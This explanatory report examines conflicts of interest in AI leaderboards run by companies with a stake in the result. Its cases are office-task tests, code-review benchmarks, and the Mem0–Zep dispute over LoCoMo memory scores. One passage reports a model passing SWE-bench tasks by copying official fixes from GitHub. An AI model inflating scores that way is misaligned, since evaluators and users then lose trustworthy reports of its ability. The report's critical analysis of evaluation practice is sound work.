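# Conflicts of interest in AI leaderboards run by companies with a stake in the result

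## What is a vendor-run leaderboard, and who has a stake in it?

An AI leaderboard is a published ranking of AI systems. Most leaderboards rank systems by their scores on one or more benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring the answers. Others rank them by the votes of users who compare two answers side by side. Universities and public bodies run some leaderboards, and companies run many of the others. Some of these companies sell AI systems, host other firms' models, or take money from the firms they rank. A leaderboard is vendor-run if a firm that builds, funds or publishes it stands to gain or lose money from the result.

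Such a firm has a conflict of interest, though it can still run a fair test. The conflict matters because a score depends on many decisions, and the firm makes most of them.

### From task to ranking

In September 2026 Iterate.ai, a company that sells AI systems to businesses, published a test of eleven systems from other firms on office work involving documents, spreadsheets, charts, software tools and databases. *IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026), whose three authors all work for Iterate.ai, describes the procedure in unusual detail.

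The company began by writing 128 tasks in seven groups, along with the golden set, which is the list of correct answers that a grader compares with a system's output. On four of the seven groups, the top six systems had median scores above 92 out of 100, so those groups did little to distinguish them. Nearly all the difference came from database work and from spreadsheet tasks that join several tabs. The choice of tasks therefore partly determines which system wins. A company that wanted a particular winner could write tasks of the kind its favoured product does well, or accept only the form of answer that product gives. It could also favour a product unintentionally, because engineers tend to write tests against the product in front of them, as Stenstrom and colleagues admit Iterate.ai did.

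It also matters who has seen the questions. If a developer's training data included them, which researchers call contamination, the model can recall an answer instead of working it out. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of about 110 studies by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, describes a 2023 test of GPT-4 on easy problems from the programming site Codeforces. The model regularly solved problems added before 5 September 2021 but none added later. Evaluators usually guard against contamination with a held-out set, meaning questions they keep from the developers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted this method for an evaluation programme it announced in July 2026, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. On a vendor-run leaderboard, however, the vendor holds the questions. Iterate.ai keeps its tasks sealed and concedes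 that readers cannot prove a private test wrong.

The evaluator also chooses the harness, the software around a model during a test, which includes the prompts, tools, number of attempts, time limits and grading code. Iterate.ai gave every system a catalogue of 25 tools and allowed twelve tool calls per task. The evaluator chooses where to run the model too. Iterate.ai tested the same open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) through two hosting companies, and it scored 26.12 on the first and 62.25 on the second. The first host refused requests with more than four images, although some tasks sent thirteen, and the second cut answers off at 32,768 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Iterate.ai ran the test only once on each host, so chance may account for part of the gap, but an evaluator who wanted a low score for that model could easily have got one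 by choosing the first host.

Prompts and settings give vendors just as much room to influence results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that developers frequently publish scores obtained with nonstandard prompting, and that third-party tests often give substantially lower ones. Some of this may be self-interest, but there may also be an innocent explanation. A prompt that does not suit a model reveals little about what the model can do, according to *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include nine countries and the European Union. Adjusting prompts is therefore legitimate if the evaluator takes equal care with every system, but a vendor can spend weeks on its own product and run its rivals on default settings. The guidance also says evaluators should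 adjust prompts on one portion of the questions and report results on another, and it lists failure to do so among the most common serious mistakes.

The number of attempts can change a score more than any prompt. Suppose a model solves a kind of task 30% of the time. If the evaluator counts a success whenever at least one of *k* independent attempts works (pass@k), the expected score is 1 − (1 − 0.3)^k, which is 30% for one attempt and about 83% for five. Both figures are correct, but a table that sets one firm's five-attempt score beside another's single-attempt score is worthless as a comparison. Iterate.ai allowed one attempt at each task.

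When a task has a definite answer, a program can grade the response, and Iterate.ai used 987 such checks. For an essay or a piece of advice, evaluators often use an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether another system's output is correct or better than an alternative. Whoever picks the judge and writes its grading instructions decides what counts as a good answer. Someone with a stake in the result could try several judges and keep one that ranks their preferred product first. The International Network advises evaluators to compare a judge's grades with human grades on a sample of answers.

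Combining many scores into one number involves another choice. Say system A scores 90 on documents and 60 on databases, while system B scores 80 and 72. With equal weights, B leads by 76 to 75. If documents count twice, A leads by 80 to about 77. In a real ranking, the order of the systems changed when Stenstrom and colleagues excluded failed responses instead of counting them as failures.

Last, the publisher decides what to print. Iterate.ai's top two systems were 0.97 points apart, with an uncertainty interval 6.4 points wide, so the authors grouped the systems instead of ranking them individually. A marketing department could have announced a winner from the same data. It could also have practised selective reporting, which means running more tests, variants or settings than one publishes and choosing which to publish based on the results.

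### Conflict of interest, bias, error and fraud

Medicine has well-developed terms for this situation. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of a 2009 US Institute of Medicine report, defines a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgment about a primary one. For a researcher, the primary interest is the integrity of the research. The secondary interest may be money, promotion or a favour to a friend, and policies concentrate on money largely because it is easier to measure. A conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest influences anybody, so finding one is not a judgment of the person involved.

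Lawyers define a conflict of interest a little differently. According to Rodwin's *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* (2018), a conflict exists when someone has an obligation to serve a party or perform a role and also has incentives or divided loyalties that encourage a breach. Rodwin agrees that a conflict is not misconduct in itself, but he objects that the Institute of Medicine's definition departs from legal usage and that writers who build on it treat every possible source of bias as a conflict.

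The disagreement bears on whether a vendor-run leaderboard involves a conflict of interest. A company that advertises its own product owes the reader no loyalty, so on Rodwin's definition a vendor's test in a sales brochure may involve an interest but no conflict. The obligation arguably begins when the company offers its test as a neutral comparison. The company then closely resembles Rodwin's example of an institutional conflict, in which an institution evaluates a medicine while earning income from its sale.

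The US rules for research funded by the Public Health Service, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 50.603 Definitions* (2018), cover any significant financial interest that could directly and significantly affect the "design, conduct, or reporting" of the research. Such an interest could affect a benchmark at the same three stages: design (the tasks and the golden set), conduct (the harness and the grading), and reporting (the final table).

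Bias means that a result unfairly favors some models. A test can be biased even if nobody has a stake in it, for instance when every question is in English, and a firm with a large stake can still produce an unbiased test. Errors can happen without anyone intending them, as when a tester blames a model for a hosting company's refusal to accept images. Fraud requires deliberate deception. A conflict of interest raises the risk of bias and can provide a motive for fraud, but it is not evidence of either.

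A company accused of a conflict of interest may ask critics to judge its results rather than its interests. Doctors make the same argument, and the National Academies reply that outsiders can seldom establish motives, that influence can work on people without their noticing, and that most people affected by a decision cannot judge whether it was sound. The last point should be weaker for leaderboards than for medicine when readers have the tasks, answers and code to rerun the test, but they seldom do. Eriksson and colleagues cite an analysis of 24 prominent language-model benchmarks in which only four came with scripts to replicate the results, and at most ten reported repeated runs or statistical significance.

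### Five kinds of stake

The stakes differ in who pays whom, and so in the direction in which they might push a score.

- **A firm ranks its own product.** Greptile, which sells an AI code reviewer, published a comparison of AI code reviewers in which its own came first.
- **A firm ranks its customers.** Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, sells evaluation services to AI labs whose models appear in its rankings.
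- **A firm ranks a company that owns part of it.** Scale AI publishes leaderboards that cover models from Meta, which bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025.
- **A firm funds or owns the test that grades it.** OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and then advertised its o3 model's score on it, as Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, recount.
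- **A firm depends on the ranked company for access.** Iterate.ai tested a model through a host whose terms forbid benchmarking, and withheld the host's name for that reason.

Iterate.ai's own position is close to the first kind but does not quite match it. None of its products appears in its ranking, but competitors sell several of the systems that do. It gave no vendor notice of the test or a chance to reply before publication. Stenstrom and colleagues argue that leaving out the company's own products does not remove the conflict, because the company developed the tasks against its own systems, and they write that no design can mitigate it. This candour deserves some credit because readers then know what to discount for, though it does not change the company's incentives.

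### Why companies run the tests

Private companies run leaderboards partly because testing AI is expensive. Running an AI agent (a system that uses tools to work through a task in many steps) once through SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, costs several hundred dollars. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports a cost above $2,200 for the most expensive model on a related test with images. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight academic benchmarks at roughly $800, and the total for 242 runs at about $46,000. *Messier* (2026), which released about $10,000 worth of evaluations to other researchers, warns that rising costs widen the gap between rich and poor research groups. *The Price of Progress* (2025) concludes that such costs make independent and academic benchmarking prohibitively expensive and explain the rise of private evaluators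 such as Artificial Analysis.

Calling the cost "prohibitive" is probably too strong in general. Iterate.ai spent a total of $245.99 to run eleven systems. But that paid for only one run of each, which is too few to separate skill from luck, and it leaves out the labour of writing 128 tasks and their answers. For many tests, that labour is likely to be a larger obstacle than the cost of running the systems.

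Companies have an advantage over universities in building AI tests. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, according to research that Eriksson and colleagues cite, and its datasets, computing power and skilled staff now far exceed those of universities. A firm that sells software to offices also knows what office work looks like, so its test may be more realistic than a professor's, but the same business makes the test less independent.

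Companies also have a commercial stake in their scores. Eriksson and colleagues report that benchmarks help companies attract customers and investors, and that many began inside the industry, around tasks with a high potential economic reward. Companies have reportedly spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to reach top scores on tests such as ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) also notes. Eriksson and colleagues work for the European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act and so has an interest in how companies test models. Their review selected papers whose main subject was the failings of benchmarks, so it covers the complaints well but is a poor guide to how common each failing is.

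Branford and Kraft take the commercial argument further. They argue that labs can cause harm without acting in bad faith, because each sensibly pursues the scores that bring it prestige and customers, and the combined effect is that well-funded labs set the terms on which everyone else competes. Both work at German research institutions, which puts them on the less wealthy side of the competition they describe.

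### Who relies on the scores

Buyers are the most obvious audience. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of evaluation reports. Branford and Kraft add engineers, regulators and journalists who report on AI progress. There is less evidence about investors. The review literature documents companies presenting scores to them, but this does not show that investors act on those scores.

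*The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) is the only direct study of researchers, and it is small. It draws on interviews with eight computer scientists, recruited through the University of Waterloo in Canada and by personal referral. Seven of the eight knew that companies can game leaderboards that use fixed questions. The paper reports that all eight distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough way to narrow a search. The rest of the data don't quite fit that finding, since five of the eight had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand, and only three described using one as a filter. Seven chose their models mainly on the advice of colleagues, whom they trusted more than third-party evaluators. They trusted vendors least.

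Researchers in language processing may have to follow leaderboards even if they distrust them. All three specialists interviewed from that field said that peer reviewers expect a comparison with the top-ranked models. Researchers in human–computer interaction, privacy and computer systems reported no such pressure. Sadeghi and colleagues state that eight interviews cannot support general claims. The participants were all students or postdoctoral researchers, and the study did not set out to cover corporate buyers or investors.

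## Why do sellers of agent tools keep winning their own tests?

Companies that sell AI agents often publish tests comparing their products with their rivals', and the publisher's product nearly always wins. The markets for AI code review and agent memory are good examples of how this happens, because competing companies there have tested many of the same products on the same material and announced different winners.

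### Fifty bugs, two winners

Programmers usually submit a change to shared software as a pull request, which colleagues read before accepting it. An AI code reviewer also reads the pull request and comments on code that looks wrong. Greptile's *AI Code Review Evaluation (2025)* compared five such reviewers, including Greptile's own, in July 2025.

Greptile picked five open-source projects in five programming languages and found ten real bugs in the history of each. It traced each bug to the change that introduced it, then opened a new pull request that reintroduced the bug. Each product reviewed all 50 pull requests on its default settings and was credited with a catch if it commented on the faulty code and explained the consequence. Greptile's own product caught 41 bugs, Cursor's 29, GitHub Copilot 27, CodeRabbit 22 and Graphite 3.

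Some of these choices were sound. The bugs were real, no product got special settings, and readers can follow links to the comments each tool made. But Greptile calls the evaluation "independent" even though it picked the bugs, wrote the scoring rule, checked the answers by hand and sells the winning product. The rule also ignored false alarms, so tools were not penalized for commenting too much. Elsewhere on the same page, Greptile rates its own product's noise as high and Cursor's as low.

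Fifty bugs is a small sample. If they were a random draw from all such bugs, the 95% interval around Greptile's 82% would run from about 69% to 90%, and the interval around Cursor's 58% from about 44% to 71%. Those ranges overlap slightly, but both tools were tested on the same bugs, so their results can be compared bug by bug. In the worst case for Greptile, Cursor caught all nine bugs that Greptile missed, and Greptile caught 21 that Cursor missed. Two equally good tools would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time. So luck is a poor explanation for Greptile's lead over Cursor, though it could easily explain Cursor's lead over Copilot. The choice of bugs and the scoring rule are more plausible explanations, and the intervals don't account for either.

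In December 2025 Augment Code, a competing vendor, reran the test with seven products, including its own. The pull requests contained real problems besides the ones Greptile had looked for, so Augment added them to the golden set (Utture, *We benchmarked 7 AI code review tools on large open-source projects*, 2025). Augment also counted false alarms, so it needed more than one measure. Precision is the share of a tool's comments that match an issue in the golden set. Recall is the share of those issues that the tool found. The F-score (or F1) combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), which is low whenever either of them is low. A tool that makes 20 comments, ten of them correct, on code with 40 known issues has a precision of 50%, a recall of 25% and an F-score of 33%.

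| Product | Caught in Greptile's test | Precision in Augment's test | Recall in Augment's test | F-score in Augment's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augment | not tested | 65% | 55% | 59% |
| Cursor | 58% | 60% | 41% | 49% |
| Greptile | 82% | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Codex | not tested | 68% | 29% | 41% |
| CodeRabbit | 44% | 36% | 43% | 39% |
| Claude Code | not tested | 23% | 51% | 31% |
| GitHub Copilot | 54% | 20% | 34% | 25% |
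| Graphite | 6% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Greptile's product scored 82% when Greptile tested it and 45% when a rival did, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. Between the tests, the golden set and the scoring rule both changed, and the products had five more months of development. The longer golden set alone could explain the whole drop, even if both companies counted correctly. For example, if it held 150 issues, a tool that still caught 41 of the original 50 and caught 27 of the 100 new ones would have a recall of 68/150, or 45%.

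The two tests' results are also more alike than their headlines suggest. Four products appear in both, and recall in Augment's test is the closest measure to Greptile's catch rate. On recall, Greptile's product still beats the other three, though its lead over Cursor falls from 24 points to 4. It dropped to third place overall because Augment entered its own product and because false alarms lowered Greptile's score more than Cursor's. Claude Code's rank depends heavily on the scoring rule, since it comes second of seven on recall but sixth on F-score.

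Augment's method also had a weakness. Its staff went through each pull request by hand and checked the issues against the tools' outputs. If they decide that a comment by Augment's tool describes a real problem and add that problem to the golden set, the set gains an issue that the tool has already found. This can happen with any tool's comments, but people probably find it easier to agree with a product they helped design. Augment published the corrected data, so outsiders can look for this bias. In marketing the result, Utture credits Augment with the highest precision, although Codex has a higher figure in the same post.

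### A market in which everybody is first

By February 2026, at least six vendors had published tests of AI code reviewers. Jai (2026) surveyed them in *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins* and found that each vendor's product had won its own test. Jai writes for DeepSource, which also sells a code reviewer and had just published benchmarks. Jai discloses this at the start of the post.

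| Publisher and winner | Material | Winner's score |
|---|---|---|
| Greptile | 50 reintroduced bugs in 5 projects | 82% recall |
| Augment | Greptile's set with more issues added | 59% F-score |
| Propel | Augment's set | 64% F-score |
| Entelligence | 67 bugs in the same 5 projects | 47.2% F-score |
| Qodo | 580 issues inserted into 100 pull requests | 60.1% F-score |
| Macroscope | 118 bugs in 45 projects | 48% detection rate |

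Chance cannot explain these wins. Greptile tested five products, Augment seven, and Entelligence and Qodo eight each, including their own. If each winner had been picked at random, all four companies would have won their own tests about once in 2,240 tries.

Vendors could also keep winning their own tests without rigging them. A vendor usually tests its newest release, so each company may really have been ahead when it published. A vendor whose product came third would also have little reason to publish, and outsiders cannot count the tests that companies ran but didn't publish. Jai puts most weight on a bias much like the one Iterate.ai admitted to, in which people who design a test also build their product to meet its criteria, whether they mean to or not.

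Deciding what counts as a real bug is especially hard in code review. Security researchers keep public catalogues of known vulnerabilities, but no such catalogue exists for ordinary mistakes, and competent reviewers often disagree about them, so each vendor has to set its own standard. Entelligence had three language models write reviews, kept the issues that a majority of them raised, and then had its own staff check the list. Qodo had a language model insert bugs into real pull requests. Jai objects that nobody knows whether inserted bugs resemble the ones people make, and that Qodo had not published the list of inserted bugs needed to check its scores. Qodo replies in *AI Code Review Benchmarks* that people validated the inserted issues, but concedes that they may not match natural defects.

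DeepSource's own test avoids some of these problems. It uses 165 real vulnerabilities, its LLM judge doesn't see which tool wrote which comment, and the company has published every verdict. But DeepSource chose which vulnerabilities to keep, and it dropped those in files of 1,000 lines or more to save time. That could help a tool that struggles with long files. Jai acknowledges that no third party had verified the results.

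### A neutral test built on the vendors' answers

Jai wanted a test that no single vendor controls. In February 2026, Martian, an AI company, launched a candidate called *Code Review Bench*. Its documentation says that "every company grades its own homework" and describes two rankings meant to check each other.

The offline ranking uses 50 pull requests from the five projects in Greptile's test. An LLM judge compares each tool's comments with a golden set, which has 173 issues by Qodo's count, to calculate precision and recall. The material came from vendors. Bansal (2026), in *CodeRabbit tops the first independent AI code review benchmark*, writes that two other companies had curated the original list of bugs. In a post about its own results, Qodo says it came second in most categories to the company whose internal benchmark Martian had used, presumably Augment. Although a neutral organisation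 ran the test, the golden set still reflected a competitor's decisions about what counts as an issue.

For the online ranking, Martian collects recent public pull requests on which an AI reviewer has commented. It then uses a language model to judge, from the changes developers made afterwards, which comments led to fixes. Precision here is the share of the tool's suggestions that match a fix, and recall is the share of fixes that the tool had suggested. Because the pull requests are recent, a model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. But the calculation leaves out bugs that nobody noticed, so this recall doesn't measure how many of the existing bugs a tool finds. Developers also make some fixes because the tool suggested them, so a tool can raise its recall by prompting many easy changes. Qodo reports that Martian calls these figures proxies and considers direct comparison between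 tools unreliable, since each tool works on a different mix of projects.

The vendors' criticisms of the two rankings are correct, but they closely follow the vendors' interests. CodeRabbit leads the online ranking, and Bansal stresses that the offline golden set is incomplete, so real bugs missing from it count as false alarms against a tool that comments a lot. Qodo does well offline and stresses the defects of the online measure.

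Martian's own stake is less clear. According to shmulc in *Stop “Vibe Merging”*, Martian mainly researches interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Qodo describes Martian as independent of the products it ranks, but the benchmark's documentation doesn't explain how Martian makes money. Martian is also open to requests from the companies it ranks. The first run used an old version of Qodo's product, and Martian worked with Qodo to test the latest release instead. The change was fair to Qodo, but it would disadvantage any competitor whose old version stayed in the table.

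Soon after the launch, several vendors announced that they had come first.

- Baz was first on precision and on the online F0.5 score, as Eisenkot reports in *Baz #1 in Precision in independent Code Review Bench* (2026).
- CodeRabbit was first on the online F-score, with 51.2%.
- Qodo was first on the hardest bugs, with an F-score of 70.6%.
- CodeAnt AI claimed first place in four narrower categories, among them security patches and missing tests, on CodeAnt AI's *The #1 Ranked AI Code Reviewer*.

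These claims can all be true, or nearly so, because Martian's dashboard lets users filter the results by language, kind of project, kind of change, severity and size. Users can also change how much precision (P) counts relative to recall (R) in the score, F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R). Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary F-score, while β = 0.5 favours precision and therefore tools that comment rarely. If 20 equally good tools competed in 30 categories and chance decided each winner, a given tool would have a probability of 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%, of winning at least one category. Real categories overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a seller that checks enough of them will usually find one its tool wins.

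Some of the winning categories were tiny. Qodo's recall on the hardest bugs was 85.7%, which, together with its F-score, fits six of seven issues found with four false alarms, or a multiple of those counts. In CodeAnt AI's table for security patches, every tool has a recall of 33.3%, 66.7% or 100%, which suggests that the category held three issues, in which case one more catch would raise a tool's recall by 33 points. CodeAnt AI's first place there was a tie with a version of Qodo's product. Its chart for medium and large pull requests carries a "#1" label but shows Qodo ahead by 67% to 55%.

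CodeRabbit had far more data, nearly 300,000 pull requests, but Bansal overstates the result. From a recall of 53.5%, Bansal concludes that CodeRabbit "finds more real bugs than anyone else", which the online measure cannot support. Bansal admits in the post that CodeRabbit scored lower offline but doesn't give that score.

### Agent memory and the rival's settings

Code review tools need little preparation, but agent memory products, which store facts from past conversations for an AI agent to use later, need careful installation. A company that tests a competitor's memory product has to set it up first, and may do it badly.

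Mem0 sells such a product. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025), a paper by five of the company's researchers, compared two versions of it with other systems on LoCoMo, a 2024 academic benchmark of questions about ten long conversations. The researchers left out the questions that the conversations don't answer, and an LLM judge marked the rest. The basic version scored 66.88%, and a version that also stores relationships between facts scored 68.44%. Zep, a competing product, scored 65.99%.

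The Mem0 paper reports a margin of about 0.15 points on each score, but this covers only the variation between ten repeated runs. With 1,540 questions, the sampling error on a single score is about 2.4 points either way. Mem0's basic version led Zep by 0.89 points, so the two were nearly tied. Zep also won one of the four types of question, although the abstract says Mem0's methods "consistently outperform" every existing memory system.

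Neither product beat the simplest alternative, which uses no memory system and gives the model the entire conversation every time. That approach scored 72.90%. Mem0 can fairly answer that it is slow. The slowest 5% of responses took more than 17 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds for the basic version of Mem0. Mem0's paper therefore makes a good case for the product's speed and cost, although its headline claim was about accuracy.

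Zep responded in *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics*, blaming Mem0's set-up. Zep expects one human user and one assistant, but Mem0 had labelled both speakers as the user, which could make Zep treat them as one person whose identity kept changing. Mem0 had also pasted dates into the message text instead of using Zep's field for them, and had run Zep's searches one after another instead of at the same time. The last complaint concerns only speed, but the other two problems could plausibly have lowered the accuracy score. Zep reran the test with its own settings and now reports 75.14%.

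Zep originally claimed 84%, according to Atlan, a data-software company that has compared the two products. Mem0 recalculated the result as 58.44%, alleging that Zep had wrongly included the questions without answers. Zep then revised its score to 75.14%, and its post includes a correction admitting an error in the earlier calculation. Zep's product has therefore had four scores on one benchmark, from 58% to 84%, and Mem0 produced the two lowest. Mem0's own figures have had problems too. Hebb Mind's *LoCoMo*, from a rival project, cites a user who ran Mem0's public test code and got about 20%.

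OpenAI may have had a stronger complaint than Zep. OpenAI's memory feature had no interface for outside software, so Chhikara and colleagues put whole conversations into ChatGPT and asked it to produce memories with dates. Most of the memories lacked dates, and the feature scored 21.71% on questions about time. Mem0 bases its claim of a 26% improvement over OpenAI on the feature's overall score of 52.90%. The paper correctly calls this a relative improvement, and the absolute difference is 14 percentage points.

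The dispute has continued with newer versions and higher scores. In April 2026 Mem0 put itself ahead of Zep, while Zep's *Agent memory built for production* puts Zep ahead of Mem0. Another vendor, Memori Labs, has a table that ranks its own product first among memory systems, with 81.95%.

| Publisher of the LoCoMo scores | Zep | Mem0 | Whole conversation, no memory system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chhikara and colleagues (Mem0), 2025 | 65.99% | 68.44% | 72.90% |
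| Zep, 2025, after correction | 75.14% | 68.44%, from Mem0 | about 73%, from Mem0 |
| Memori Labs | 79.09% | 62.47% | 87.52% |
| Mem0, April 2026 | 80.32–83%, from Zep | 91.6% | not given |
| Zep, 2026 | 94.7% | 91.6% | not given |

Companies often copy a competitor's score instead of measuring it, and the copied score may be out of date. Zep's 2026 page lists the same accuracy and amount of retrieved text (6,956 tokens) for Mem0 that Mem0 had published, so Zep apparently copied both. Mem0's *AI Memory Benchmarks* (2026), updated in September, casts doubt on Zep's 94.7% by citing "third-party tests" that found 75.1%. The third party is ByteRover, another memory vendor. Its figures for Zep and Mem0, 75.1% and 66.9%, match those the two companies published in 2025, so ByteRover may not have tested anything. Mem0's page also labels the company's own LoCoMo score self-reported in one table and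 verified in another.

The choice of answering model also affects the score. AutoMem, which also makes memory software, points out that the reported score for the memory system Mastra is 84.23% with one answering model and 94.87% with another. Other vendors compare scores that measure different things. According to Vectorize's *MemPalace Benchmarks Debunked*, the makers of MemPalace compared how often it retrieves the right document with how often rival systems answer the question correctly. Retrieving the document is easier, so the comparison favoured MemPalace. Vectorize makes one of those rival systems, Hindsight.

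### A faulty answer key

The companies were arguing over a flawed test. Zep had complained that LoCoMo's conversations are short enough for a model to read whole, that some questions are ambiguous or name the wrong speaker, and that none test whether a system notices when a fact has changed. These criticisms were reasonable, but Zep had a stake in the benchmark it recommended instead, LongMemEval, because it had already published good results on it.

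*We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) supported much of the criticism. It found errors in 99 of the 1,540 reference answers, or 6.4%. One answer identifies a car as a Ferrari 488 GTB, although the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and the picture's caption only a red sports car. Another gives a Sunday as the date for "last Saturday." In 24 cases, the question or answer credits a statement to the wrong speaker.

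A system that answered every question correctly would therefore score about 93.6%. Zep claims 94.7%, which is higher. That could happen without Zep doing anything wrong, since a lenient judge could mark correct answers as matching a wrong key, or accept vague ones. But the newest scores are too close to the limit of the test for a three-point gap to mean much.

The judge was lenient. penfieldlabs wrote a deliberately wrong answer to every question and gave them to the judge model, using the same settings as published evaluations. The judge accepted 62.81% of them. It caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted most answers that stayed on topic and gave no details. penfieldlabs goes too far in concluding that nobody can interpret score differences smaller than 63 points. If the judge accepted 63% of all wrong answers, no system could be expected to score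 below 63%, yet OpenAI's memory feature got 52.90% in Mem0's paper. Real systems evidently make many mistakes that the judge catches. The leniency favours a system that finds the right conversation but misses the detail, which is a common way for memory software to fail.

Flaws like these spread when researchers reuse the data. *Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposed a successor that tests subtler kinds of memory, but according to penfieldlabs it keeps all 1,540 of the old questions, including the errors. Mem0 has also built its own benchmark, DolphinBench, in which agents carry out tasks in simulated apps, and the leading entry uses Mem0. Mem0 did check that an agent can pass each test with the relevant history and fails without it, which is a good safeguard.

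### The sponsor's drug and the sponsor's software

Most of these results could have come from people who thought they were testing fairly. A company has more reason to investigate a bad result than a good one. If Zep's account is right, Mem0's set-up errors helped Mem0, and the mistake in Zep's first calculation helped Zep. Each company published the flattering number, and its competitor objected. If either company's product had unexpectedly come last, its engineers would probably have looked for a mistake promptly.

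Companies also build their products around the quality they choose to measure. Eisenkot writes that Baz optimises for precision because programmers stop reading a noisy tool, whereas Qodo argues that a missed bug is worse than some extra noise. Buyers could reasonably take either view of what a good reviewer does, but the view a test adopts determines which company comes first.

Drug companies sponsor many trials of their own products, and researchers have found a similar pattern in the results, although Jai considers the industry a better model on the grounds that drug companies don't design and run their own trials. *Effectiveness of second generation antipsychotics*, a systematic review, found that when industry-funded trials reported a difference between two newer antipsychotic drugs, it favoured the funder's drug in five of six cases. The review also cites an earlier review in which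 nine out of ten head-to-head studies favoured the company that paid for them.

In drug trials, the winner changes with the sponsor, which cannot be explained by better drugs attracting more funding. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* found that sponsorship was the main factor associated with the outcome of industry-funded comparisons of statins, which lower cholesterol. *Factors Associated with Results and Conclusions of Trials of Thiazolidinediones* found that two diabetes drugs did worse when a competitor sponsored the trial. However, *Are the results of open randomised controlled trials comparing antipsychotic drugs*, a study mainly about the effect of blinding, found that sponsored drugs had no advantage on average on one outcome, the rate at which patients stopped treatment for any reason.

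The diabetes result suggests that a cautious reader of vendors' software tests should treat a company's score for its own product as probably too high and its score for a competitor's as probably too low. That puts Zep's 2025 LoCoMo score between 58% and 75%, a range that also includes Mem0's best score and the score for reading the whole conversation.

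## How do the harness and the settings favour particular models?

Zep complained that a competitor had set up Zep's product badly. The same complaint can arise in comparisons of AI models, because the evaluator's choice of harness and settings can change the ranking even when the questions and golden set stay the same.

### What each setting does to a score

The prompt is the easiest thing to change. When OpenAI tested GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified in August 2025, it added a short instruction to verify solutions thoroughly. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), the same instruction did not help o3, an older OpenAI model. An evaluator who gave both models that prompt would favour GPT-5 even while treating them identically.

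Tools matter too, and internet access may matter most. Coding benchmarks often use bugs that programmers fixed long ago, so the fix is usually on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading model that passed 351 of the benchmark's 731 tasks by copying the official solution from GitHub. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those 351. The 114 lost tasks are worth nearly 16 percentage points, though ordinary variation between runs may explain some of the loss.

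An evaluator can also let a model try each question several times and take the most common answer. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right on each yes/no question, and its attempts are independent. A majority vote of five attempts is right if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ ≈ 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 0.68.

Voting raises the score from 60% to about 68% although the model hasn't changed. A model that is right 40% of the time would drop to 32%, because voting favours the answer a model gives most often. On questions with many possible answers, voting can help even a model that is usually wrong, as long as its wrong answers differ from one another. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, voting doesn't change its score.

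Pass@k, which needs only one success, is more generous than voting. A model that succeeds on 50% of single attempts would score about 94% with four. Guessing by coin toss would do equally well on yes/no questions, so pass@k only makes sense when a correct answer is hard to reach by chance. Even then, a user has to know which attempt to keep, so some systems add a scorer, such as a second model or a set of software tests, to pick the most promising one. If the scorer picks a correct attempt 80% of the time when there is one, the final score is 80% of 94%, or 75%. SWE-bench's main leaderboard for its Verified tasks lists simple systems together with systems that make several attempts and review them.

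A chart that mixes these settings can put the weaker model first:

| Setting | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 60% | 65% |
| Majority vote of five | 68% | 76% |
| At least one of four correct | 97% | 98% |

Model B leads in every row. But if model A's maker reports A's voted score of 68% beside B's single-attempt score of 65%, A appears to be ahead, even though both numbers are accurate.

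Many models also let the user choose how much they reason before answering. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at five effort settings, whose costs per task differ by a factor of up to 2.9. The Xhigh setting scores higher than Max and the other three, so paying for more reasoning doesn't always help. The effect of reasoning can also depend on the harness. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, switched off reasoning in a small open-weight Qwen model and ran it on 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Its score fell by 11 points in one harness, equivalent to only five tasks, and rose by 2.2 and 3.4 points in two others.

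Limits on how much text a model can process at a time hurt some set-ups more than others. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) restricted a model to 20,480 tokens at a time. When Lewis changed how the harness managed that space, the number of complete solutions rose from 43 to 72 out of 169. With much more space, the two set-ups produced similar results on the same benchmark.

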